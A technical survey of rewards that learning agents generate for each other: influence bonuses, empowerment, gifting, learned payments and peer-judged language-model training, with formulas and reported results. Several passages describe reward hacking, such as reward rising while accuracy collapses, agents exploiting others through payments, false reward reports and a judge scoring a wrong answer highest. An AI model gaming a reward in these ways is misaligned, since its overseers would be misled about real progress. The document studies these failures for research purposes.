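# Rewards that learning agents generate for one another in multi-agent reinforcement learning

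## What it means to take rewards from other agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that brought high rewards more likely. People normally decide in advance where the reward comes from, such as the score of a video game, an answer key for mathematics problems, or a suite of tests that code has to pass. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents into one environment, where they compete, cooperate, or both.

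Some methods take the reward itself from other agents. An agent may earn reward because it changed what another agent did, because another agent judged its answer to be good, or because its answer helped to predict what another agent would say. These rewards are attractive because they can replace reference answers, which are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives this as the reason for the interest in training without reference answers. The risk is that if nobody outside the system defines what counts as good, the reward can rise while nothing that anyone wanted improves.

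### Policies, returns and Markov games

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, nearly always a neural network. It takes in the current situation, the state, and assigns a probability to each action open to the agent. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one, though it is often simpler to treat a whole answer as a single action. Because a good action may pay off late, agents train on the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and shrinks the distant ones:

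$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example with γ = 0.99 from Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). It consists of a set of agents, the states they share, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one reward function per agent. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019), every agent acts on the state $s_t$, the system moves to $s_{t+1}$, and agent $i$ receives $R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $a_t$ lists the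 actions of all the agents. Each agent's return therefore depends on every agent's policy, and a policy that worked earlier may fail because the others have since learned.

The smallest interesting case is the prisoner's dilemma, a Markov game with a single state. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In Murphy's version, both get −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. We can complete the example by giving a lone defector 0 and its partner −5. Defecting then earns a higher reward whatever the partner does (0 against −1, or −3 against −5), so two agents that each learn from their own reward end up with −3 each, although both would get −1 if they cooperated.

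Now suppose each agent gives its partner 3 extra points whenever the partner cooperates. Cooperating is then the better move, earning 2 rather than 0 against a cooperator and −2 rather than −3 against a defector. But training can also change how the agents award the bonus. If both learn to award 3 points whatever the partner does, the bonus no longer favours cooperation, and defecting is again the better move. If the original scores are removed and only the bonus counts, two agents that always defect and always award each other the bonus earn the highest possible reward. Many of the problems with real systems already appear in this simple game.

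A reward can depend on another agent's behaviour and still be predefined. Before anyone added the bonus, each agent's payoff already depended on its partner's move, but it was a predefined reward because people had written the payoff table. The same is true of chess programs that learn by self-play, which means training against copies of themselves. The opponent makes winning harder or easier, but the rules of chess determine who has won. With an interaction reward, another agent's behaviour does the scoring that the payoff table and the rules of chess do in these examples.

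### How the number changes the policy

Most of the language-model systems use policy-gradient training. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and the update raises the probability of answers that did better than average and lowers the rest. For $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a question $x$, the update follows the direction

$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_j - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x),$$

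where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters θ and $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group. With four answers, one of them right, the average is 0.25; the right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all four get the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The formula has no slot for where $r_j$ came from. An answer key, a vote and another agent's opinion all enter at the same place, so swapping one for another is technically easy.

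Designers often add a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

and is zero when the two are equal. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the current policy and a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. A large β keeps the policy close to home. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a protection against reward hacking, that is, raising the reward without bringing about what the designers wanted, and notes that some recent work leaves it out. The penalty is blind to direction, though: it charges as much for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards worse ones.

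The last component is a language model used as a judge. It reads a question and an answer, and is instructed to end its response with a score in a fixed format. A program then extracts the score and converts it into a reward. This is useful for open-ended tasks that have no answer key, but any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the reward.

### Three sources of reward

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) usefully sorts training methods by where the reward comes from. The paper describes a system in which language models learn by discussing each other's answers.

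- A predefined reward comes from something that people fixed before training: a game score, an answer key, a test suite, or a separate reward model that stays frozen.
- A reward intrinsic to one agent comes from that agent's own experience or outputs.
- An interaction reward comes from what other agents do, say or predict.

Usage of the word "intrinsic" varies. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what an agent observes during its lifetime. Read literally, this definition could include rewards based on the behaviour of the agent's neighbours, and Xue and colleagues sometimes call their own interaction rewards intrinsic. Here the word covers signals that a single agent could compute with nobody else around. The classic example is curiosity, which rewards the agent for meeting things it predicts badly. Another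 is empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choice of action determines the state that follows. In Belikov's grid world, an agent in the central cell can reach four different cells and scores two bits, the highest possible score.

For language models, the intrinsic signals are mostly confidence and agreement. A confidence reward rises when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. An agreement reward compares several of the model's answers to the same question and favors the most common one. In self-rewarding, a closely related method, one model both answers and judges its own answers. Xue and colleagues ran self-rewarding as a baseline on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. When the model answered alone, its scores on all seven benchmarks changed by less than one point, with two rising, four falling and one staying the same. This result does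 not support self-rewarding, but it is only weak evidence against it because Xue and colleagues were testing a competing method.

### What majority voting teaches a single model

Majority voting is the simplest way to train a model without an answer key. The model answers a question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. Researchers have studied this method closely, which makes it the natural baseline for methods that involve other agents.

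He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to a single question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training on answers that a program can check.) Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. With the KL penalty in place, the best policy for this reward has

$$p^{*} = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}.$$

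With β = 1 and a majority answer that starts at a probability of 40%, the formula raises that probability to 64%. If the reference model stays fixed, the probability stays at 64%. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, as in the analysis by He and colleagues, it rises to 83% and then 93%. Real updates cover only part of each step, but they move in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on its initial majority answer, provided that the majority does not change along the way. They call this sharpening, and the proof holds whether or not the answer is right.

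Their experiments mostly agree. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, voting at first matched training with correct answers and sometimes beat it. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained the same model on 25 single problems, with a confidence reward in place of the vote, only 3 changed between right and wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. But training on problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers still turned two unseen problems from wrong to right, which does not fit this pattern.

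Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update sums the gradients of many problems and changes parameters they all share, so a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and does damage only when many wrong labels push the update in the same direction. To show this, they deliberately corrupted correct labels and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the update from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at 1 within error. Flipping the same share by a common rule, based on response length, reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made it negative. The errors of majority voting behaved like the random flips on all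 five models they measured, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

They also put the condition into a formula. As the batch of problems grows, the misdirected part of the update, measured against the correct update, settles at

$$\varepsilon\, \frac{s_e}{s_g} \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

where ε is the share of problems with a wrong label, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ tell how far each of them line up from one problem to the next. If the errors do not line up at all, $\rho_e$ is zero and so is the damage, however many labels are wrong.

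This result applies to single updates, and whole training runs give less favorable results. Over 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, training with correct answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on the MATH-500 benchmark from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with voted answers raised it to 77.2%. Longer runs can end in the collapse that He and colleagues saw, and Ding has a theory of why this happens with many training problems but not with few. In Ding's model, the answer to each problem depends on one private parameter and one parameter that all the problems share. With $N$ problems, each private parameter gets $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared one gets signal from every problem. As long as the answers are undecided, a small accidental push on the shared parameter grows, and with enough problems it grows faster than the private parameters. The model then gives the same answer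 to every problem and receives full reward. Removing the shared direction from a small Transformer prevented the collapse entirely.

More problems help in one account and hurt in the other, but the two accounts are probably compatible. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive steps were nearly unrelated but accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would. A weak direction shared by these errors, though harmless in one update, could drive Ding's mechanism over hundreds of updates, but neither paper tests this.

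### Degrees of replacement

"Replacing the reward" can mean several things, and papers are not always clear about which. In the mildest version, the designers keep the predefined reward and add to it. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) adds an agent's own intrinsic reward to the external one, $r_t = r_{e,t} + r_{i,t}$. A bonus for influencing other agents can be added in the same way.

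Stronger versions have no predefined reward. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) is an early case, based on estimates of how much choice an agent has. These systems still depend heavily on human judgement. Xue and colleagues use no answer key in training, but they chose the 2,000 training questions, the agents' roles, the starting model and the formula that turns a judge's score into reward. In He and colleagues' R-Zero, an agent called the proposer also writes the problems. It earns most when the solver is about 50% confident, a target set by people.

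| Degree | What trains the agents | What people still choose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Predefined reward plus interaction reward | The score, its weight against the bonus, and everything below | Influence bonuses in simulated games |
| Replaced on human-chosen tasks | Interaction reward | Tasks, roles, starting model, formula | Xue and colleagues |
| Replaced on agent-made tasks | Rewards from the agents' own outputs | Roles, starting model, formula | R-Zero |
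| Replaced throughout | Rewards under rules that the agents wrote | Only the starting point | None of the systems named here |

It matters which row a method belongs to, because a success in the second row may owe a good deal to the people who picked the questions. The bottom row is more a limiting case than a design, since somebody has to write the first formula.

### The alignment question

In the standard single-agent problem, nobody can compute the true reward, so training maximises a proxy instead. Designers hope that the true reward rises with the proxy.

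When several agents learn, the proxy changes during training. Let $J(\pi, \phi)$ be the average reward that a solver with policy $\pi$ gets from a judge with policy $\phi$, and let $U(\pi)$ measure the intended outcome, such as the share of correct answers. $J$ can rise because the solver's answers improve, because the solver finds wrong answers that the judge accepts, or because the judge starts giving higher rewards for the same answers. The reward curve looks the same in all three cases. The alignment question is when training that raises $J$ also raises $U$ (for which tasks, roles, starting models and formulas) and for how long.

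The damage done by a judge that is right 90% of the time depends on whether its errors follow a pattern that training can pick up, so its accuracy alone is not enough. Wilson and colleagues' condition for majority voting is a good model here because anyone with a set of correct answers can measure it. There is reason to expect that agents will have a harder time meeting it than a vote does. A judge that favors long or confident answers favors them on every question, so its errors do not average out. If the judge started as a copy of the solver, the two are also likely to make the same mistakes.

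## Rewarding agents for influencing or paying one another

Interaction rewards are older than language-model judges. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with small neural networks that moved around a grid world collecting apples, and gave them a bonus for changing what other agents did. At time $t$, agent $k$ received

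$$r_t^k = \alpha\, e_t^k + \beta\, c_t^k,$$

where $e$ is the game's own reward (one point per apple), $c$ is the agent's influence on the others, and α and β set the weight of each.

### How the influence reward works

The bonus rests on a counterfactual: how would the partner have acted if this agent had done something else? Suppose agent $k$ has just acted and agent $j$ is about to. The training program first reads off $j$'s action probabilities given what $k$ did. It then swaps in other actions that $k$ could have taken, keeps everything else in the situation fixed, and works out $j$'s probabilities for each. Averaging these, with each action weighted by how likely $k$ was to take it, gives $j$'s behaviour as it would look to someone who had not seen $k$'s move. The influence reward is the KL divergence between the two distributions, summed over the other agents:

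$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\, p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j) \Big]$$

Averaged over $k$'s actions, each term equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. An agent that always does the same thing earns no bonus, because its actual action and its average action are identical. An agent earns the bonus only if it varies its actions and others respond to the variation.

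Take a partner at a fork, with apples to the left and nothing to the right. The influencer has two possible actions and takes each half the time. After the first, the partner goes left with probability 90%. After the second, it goes right with probability 90%. The average is 50/50, so the first action earns

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The second action also earns 0.37 nats, although it sends the partner away from the apples. The formula contains the partner's action probabilities but not its reward, so it measures how much an action influences the partner without distinguishing help from harm.

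Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. In their games, for example, an agent could fire a beam, losing 1 point itself and taking 50 from any agent it hit. Another agent changing course to avoid the beam would count as strong influence under this formula.

### Three experiments with apples

Both games had five agents whose individual interests conflicted with the group's. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clear waste from a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so agents that take every apple ruin the supply.

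The first experiment computed influence directly from the partners' networks. In the second, agents sent each other symbols and earned the bonus for messages that changed what the listeners did. In the third, each agent trained an extra network to predict the others' next actions from what it could observe, and computed its own bonus from those predictions. Agents then no longer needed access to one another's networks, but prediction errors made the bonus noisy, so agents earned it only for influencing partners within their field of view.

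Jaques and colleagues reported these group totals at the end of training:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's, so agents must see each other's rewards. The influence agents needed to see only actions. In both games, agents trained with any of the three versions of the influence reward did better than agents trained on the game reward alone, but no single version beat inequity aversion in both.

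The figures come from the best settings found in a search, with five random seeds each. For Harvest, the researchers also excluded any run in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs scored very high because that agent left more apples for the others. Excluding them was reasonable and followed earlier work, but their high scores show that even the group's total reward can rise for an unwanted reason. When the researchers weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the apples, the influence agents still scored higher.

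In one Cleanup run, the bonus led the single influencer to walk only when it was chasing an apple and otherwise stand still. Agents elsewhere on the map could tell from its movement that apples had appeared where they could not see them, although no one had designed this signal.

The message experiment offers the best answer to sign-blindness. The part of each network that chose actions was trained only on apples, while the part that chose messages received the influence bonus. A listener trained this way gains nothing by reacting to messages that lead it to collect fewer apples, so a speaker should keep its influence only if its messages are useful. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more open to influence also collected more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but does not show that the messages caused the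 gain. The argument also assumes repeated encounters, because a speaker that meets a listener only once has no future influence to lose by misleading it.

In a smaller test, one agent could collect unlimited apples or first open a box in which another agent was trapped. When rewarded only for apples, it opened the box in 0% of runs; with the influence bonus, it did so in 88%. It earned the bonus because opening the box greatly changed what the trapped agent could do. Although this behavior looks kind, releasing a harmful agent would have earned the bonus too.

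In all of these experiments, the influence reward was added to the game's reward. It came closest to replacing the game's reward in Cleanup with messages, where the best setting gave the game's reward zero weight in training the speaker, though the listeners still learned their actions from the reward for collecting apples.

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, included teammates' rewards in the measure of influence. They trained the influencer to pursue the task while reducing, for each teammate, the squared gap between a predicted value and a target computed from that teammate's rewards. In a game where two agents must push a heavy box together, their method scored 147 on average, compared with 87 for social influence. In a game where both agents must reach the same room, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25%.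 Their agents also received bonuses for exploring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new measure. The gap can also shrink because a teammate's failures have become easy to predict, so the measure is at best a partial way to reward helpful influence.

### Empowerment with no task reward

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, dropped the task reward altogether. Their agents act to increase their empowerment, the measure of control that came to two bits in the middle of Belikov's grid world. In general it is the most information that an agent's next actions $U$ could carry about what its sensor will read at a later time, $Y_t$, starting from the state $x_0$:

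$$\mathcal{E}(x_0) = \max_{\pi} I(Y_t;\, U_{0:t-1} \mid x_0)$$

With several agents, one agent's actions disturb what another is trying to control. Shah and colleagues borrowed a model of this from telecommunications, the interference channel, in which several senders transmit at once and each receiver picks up the other senders as noise. Here each agent sends a signal to its own future. If every agent controls one number and senses one number, the empowerment of agent $n$ is

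$$\mathcal{E}_n = \frac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{g_{nn}^2 P_n}{\sigma^2 + \sum_{m \neq n} g_{nm}^2 P_m}\right),$$

where $g_{nm}$ is the effect of agent $m$'s action on agent $n$'s future, $P_n$ is the power available to agent $n$, and $\sigma^2$ is sensor noise. With a signal strength of 4 and sensor noise of 1, an undisturbed agent has 0.80 nats. A neighbour that adds 3 units of disturbance cuts this to 0.35. An agent can therefore gain by finding a state where its own actions matter more, or one where its neighbour's matter less.

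The full model uses matrices because an agent can usually push in several directions and has to divide its power among them. The best division follows a rule called water-filling, which treats power like water poured into a vessel whose floor is higher under directions that are noisy or hard to move. Each direction gets power equal to the depth of water above its floor. With floors at 1 and 2 and three units of power, the surface settles at 3, so the directions get 2 and 1 units. With half a unit, all of it goes to the first direction.

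Each agent's actions act as noise for the others, so when one agent changes its division, the noise floor changes for the rest. The algorithm therefore recomputes the agents' divisions one at a time, cycling through the agents until the divisions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own division. Each agent then takes the action that leads to higher empowerment, either its own ("egoistic") or that of another agent chosen in advance ("altruistic"). The program repeats this computation at every time step, using known equations of motion. It does not train a policy, but Shah and colleagues name policy training as the next step.

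The first experiment used two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the upright position, though each usually had less empowerment there than a dominant agent has. When one agent acted to increase the other's empowerment, the assisted pendulum could swing upright even with a motor too weak to do so alone.

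The second test was a simulated flock of 125 agents that fly at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. With this tendency alone, they all end up flying in the same direction. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions. In a version with 100 agents, 99 steered to maximise the empowerment of the remaining agent, the leader, which flew in the opposite direction to the rest.

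Nobody had asked for two opposing streams, or for one pendulum to pin down another. Shah and colleagues present these results as findings about how groups organise themselves, and they are interesting as such. They are discouraging as a way of getting agents to do something useful, because the outcome depended on details such as the relative strength of two motors. People also still chose the time horizon, the power limits and the sensor, which read only angles, and these choices mattered. A related objective, which counts the different views an agent could reach, had earlier made simulated agents flock together, the opposite of what happened here. Shah and colleagues suggest that empowerment could prepare a group to respond to a small steering signal, but they have not tested this.

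Belikov describes a case in which agents earn the highest possible reward without doing anything useful. One agent sends random messages, and the other has a fixed reply for each message. The sender fully controls what it hears next, so with eight possible messages it earns three bits, the maximum. The two can swap roles and continue forever. Belikov proposes limiting agents' energy so that those that only exchange messages run out.

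### What agents pay each other with

In a third approach, agents hand out reward themselves. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added an action to the game that gives reward to another agent. The gift is added to the recipient's reward in the same units as the game score, so a gift of 2 counts for as much in training as two apples worth 1 point each. These methods therefore depend on a predefined reward even more than influence does, since without a score there would be nothing to compare a gift with.

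Gifting schemes differ in where the gifted reward comes from. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what the recipient gains, so the group's total reward stays the same. In budget gifting, each agent starts an episode with an allowance that it can only give away. This allowance is added to the rewards agents earn from the task, so every gift raises the group's total, whether or not any agent plays better. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses a zero-sum scheme in which each agent divides its reward among itself and the others, in shares that depend on its inferred relationship with each of them.

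Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that in a game played once, an agent trained on its own reward always earns more by not making a zero-sum gift. No agent gives at equilibrium, so allowing gifts doesn't change the game's pure-strategy equilibria. The researchers argue that gifts still help by changing which equilibrium the agents learn to reach.

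Wang and colleagues' main example is the stag hunt, in which two agents get 2 each if both hunt. An agent that forages gets 1 whatever its partner does, and an agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version of the game. When the loss is 6, hunting has the higher expected reward only if the partner hunts more than 7 times in 8, so agents that start out acting at random tend to learn to forage. Agents that could give gifts ended up hunting together more often, both in a numerical analysis and in experiments with neural networks. Wang and colleagues explain that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting. But in a single round, the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change the difference in reward between the two, and the benefit has to come from how gifts change the course of learning.

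Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, tied payments to behaviour. Each of their agents has a second network that sees what the others do and sets a payment for each of them, up to a cap of 2 or 3 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains such a network badly. A payment takes effect only once the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later, and by then the giver's training no longer connects the two. So Yang and colleagues let the recipients update their policies first, ran a new episode, and traced the giver's reward back through the update:

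$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^{j}\big)^{T}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta^{j}} J^i$$

The first factor is the effect of agent $i$'s payment rule, $\eta^i$, on the recipient's updated parameters, $\hat\theta^j$. The second is the effect of those parameters on agent $i$'s own game reward, $J^i$. A penalty proportional to the payments keeps the giver from paying too much. The penalty applies only when training the payment network, so payments add to the recipient's reward without reducing the reward that trains the giver's policy.

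In a two-agent game where one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10, these agents came close to the best possible total of 9. Agents that trained only on their own rewards ended below zero. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. For most of training, the collector gave clearly more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it was rewarding misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and so nothing in training reinforced the distinction.

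Agents learn to make payments that benefit themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma between one agent that could pay and one ordinary learner, the paying agent learned to defect while paying the other to cooperate, and their joint game score was near −3. When both agents could pay, they reached a joint score of about −2, the score for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others, and agents in their setup cannot refuse a payment.

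### When the value of the currency changes

A payment of fixed size can become too small if the game's rewards grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026; also an extended abstract at AAMAS 2026) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other agent gets −3. An earlier method, in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, needs tokens worth at least 1 in this game. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same, but the tokens have to be worth at least 10.

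Altmann and colleagues have the agents exchange differences in reward instead. An agent whose last step went at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported figure. A lone defector reports 0, and a partner that it keeps exploiting replies −3. The defector's reward then drops by 3 and the partner's rises by 3, which swaps their rewards. Against a cooperator, an agent now earns −1 by cooperating and −3 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 0 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. The method works at any payoff scale because the differences scale with the payoffs.

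With two agents, the one that did better gives up the reward that the other receives. In larger groups, the amounts taken and given need not be equal, because the formula deducts reward from a defector only for its worst-off neighbour, while three exploited neighbours can each receive the full difference.

The experiments covered the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and Harvest with 12 agents, each with 20 runs per method. With constant rewards, the new method and the fixed tokens did about equally well in the larger games. When the rewards grew, decayed or jumped during training, the new method kept its level of cooperation, except that it faltered when rewards fell almost to zero and then recovered. The fixed tokens mostly lost theirs and sometimes did worse than no payments. The learned incentives of Yang and colleagues held up in the four-agent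 coin game but deteriorated elsewhere.

It is vulnerable to false replies. Suppose two agents cooperate and earn −1 each, but one replies −4 when the true difference is 0. The honest agent's reward drops to −5, and the other's rises to 3 if it credits itself with the same amount. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their experiments assume truthful replies.

### Choosing between them

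Rewarding influence is worth trying when agents already have a sensible reward of their own but fail to coordinate, particularly if they can see each other's actions but not each other's rewards. Rewarding influence through messages is safer than rewarding it through physical actions, because an agent can ignore a message but not a blocked path. Rewarding empowerment makes sense before there is a task, to find out what a group of machines can do, or when the aim is to keep another agent's options open, but it is a poor choice for any more specific goal.

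Payments suit conflicts of interest between agents whose scores already measure something people care about. Zero-sum gifts cancel out in the group's total, so the total still measures the same thing. Learned incentives suit cases where nobody knows in advance how large the incentives should be and the giver can model how recipients learn. Exchanging differences works better when the scale of rewards drifts, if one owner controls all the agents or can check their reports.

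Such an owner could also train every agent on the group's total reward instead of using payments. Jaques and colleagues tried something close to this, giving the other agents' rewards 85% of the weight of an agent's own. The total reward rose in both games, but in Cleanup every solution that scored above 20 points left at least one agent with no reward.

None of these methods can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An influence bonus would reward a language model equally for persuading another model to make a mistake or to avoid one, and payments only transfer a score that must already exist. Without an answer key, some agent has to assess the answer.

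## Rewarding agents by peer evaluation

In CoMAS, which Xue and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the agents themselves assess the answers. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for faults in it, and another reads the solution and the critique and scores the solution. This score determines the rewards.

### One question at all three scores

Each agent has its own weights and can fill any role. At every step the program picks one agent uniformly at random. The solver reads the question and the last two rounds of discussion and writes a solution. The critic, which the paper calls the evaluator, must then point out every error it can find. Xue and colleagues ask for errors explicitly because language models otherwise tend to agree. The judge, which the paper calls the scorer, then reads the question, the solution and the criticism, and gives a score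 τ. A 3 means the solution is correct and none of the criticisms holds, a 2 means it has real but minor flaws, and a 1 means the critic has found a fatal mistake. The solution and the criticism join the discussion, and the next round begins. With four agents, each question gets eight rounds.

The score sets two rewards:

$$r_{\text{solver}} = \frac{\tau - 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = \frac{3 - \tau}{2}$$

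The solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so the critic loses whatever the solver gains. The paper calls this a zero-sum game. Strictly, it is a constant-sum game, but the incentives are the same.

Xue and colleagues include one discussion in which all three scores appear. The problem is to find the length of a copper wire that weighs 22 grams and is 0.25 millimetres thick, given the density of copper. The right answer is about 5,000 centimetres.

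| Solver's answer | Critic's response | Score | Solver earns | Critic earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 cm, from a radius ten times too large | Finds the wrong radius, along with some errors that are not there | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 cm | Quibbles, then confirms 5,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,840 cm, from a wrong cross-section | Gives the right cross-section, then concludes that the wire is 2.38 cm long | 3 | 1 | 0 |

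The first answer deserved its 1, although the judge blamed the value of π instead of the radius. The second solution had a slip in its working, so a 2 is defensible. The 3 was a mistake that gave the highest reward to a wrong answer. One example cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that the critic's reward depends on whether the judge believes the criticism.

The judge receives 0 if the program can read a valid score from its output and −1 if it cannot. In the example, it received 0 for a good score, a debatable one and a bad one. Training therefore rewards the judge only for format, not for accuracy. Because each output is credited only with its own reward, an agent gains nothing as judge by being generous to itself. This matters because the draws are independent, so with four agents the judge scores its own solution in a quarter of the rounds. However, nothing in training makes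 the judge more accurate, and its standards can shift as the same network learns to solve and criticise.

### From scores to updates

The policy-gradient update in the introduction compares several answers to the same question. In CoMAS nearly every prompt contains a different discussion, so Xue and colleagues use an algorithm called REINFORCE++, which compares each output with the rest of the batch. For token $t$ of an output $o$, written in response to a prompt $p$, it computes

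$$A_t = r(o) - \beta \sum_{\lambda = t}^{|o|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_\lambda \mid p, o_{<\lambda})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_\lambda \mid p, o_{<\lambda})}, \qquad \hat A_t = \frac{A_t - \text{mean}(A)}{\text{std}(A)}$$

The sum is the KL penalty, and $\hat A_t$ is the token's weight in the update. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% at a time.

Suppose one agent had written all nine outputs about the wire, and these made up the whole batch and counted equally. The average reward would be 1/3 and the standard deviation 0.41. The answer of 4,840 would get a weight of +1.6, the right answer +0.4, and the answer of 49.14 a weight of −0.8. The judge's three outputs would also get −0.8, because their reward of 0 is below the average. Since the judge gets the same weight for every valid score, the weight's effect cancels out on average, and the judge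 learns to keep to the format but not when to give a 3.

The reported experiments ran without the KL penalty, whose weight is listed as 0.0. Training lasted about 31 steps, which is one pass over 2,000 questions in batches of 64. Xue and colleagues call the training stable, but it was too short to rule out a later collapse like the one He and colleagues saw in their most stable voting runs after about 1,000 steps.

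### What training changed

The main experiment used four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 2,000 questions: 600 in mathematics, 600 in programming and 800 in science. Xue and colleagues tested the agents on seven benchmarks in four setups. In two setups, a single agent either answered once or answered several times and took a vote. In the other two, agents held a conversation (the AutoGen setup) or a debate.

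Xue and colleagues compared CoMAS with self-rewarding, MAPoRL and TTRL. MAPoRL trains agents that debate, and the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) groups it with CoMAS as a method that rewards agents based on their discussion. MAPoRL normally uses a learned reward model. Xue and colleagues replaced this with a program that checks answers, so their version had access to ground truth. TTRL is the majority-voting method described in the introduction. Voting does not work for code or for these science questions, so they gave TTRL dummy rewards on 1,400 of the 2,000 questions.

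Averaging their figures over the seven benchmarks gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Setup | Untrained score | CoMAS | MAPoRL | TTRL | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 54.2 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| One agent, vote over several answers | 56.9 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
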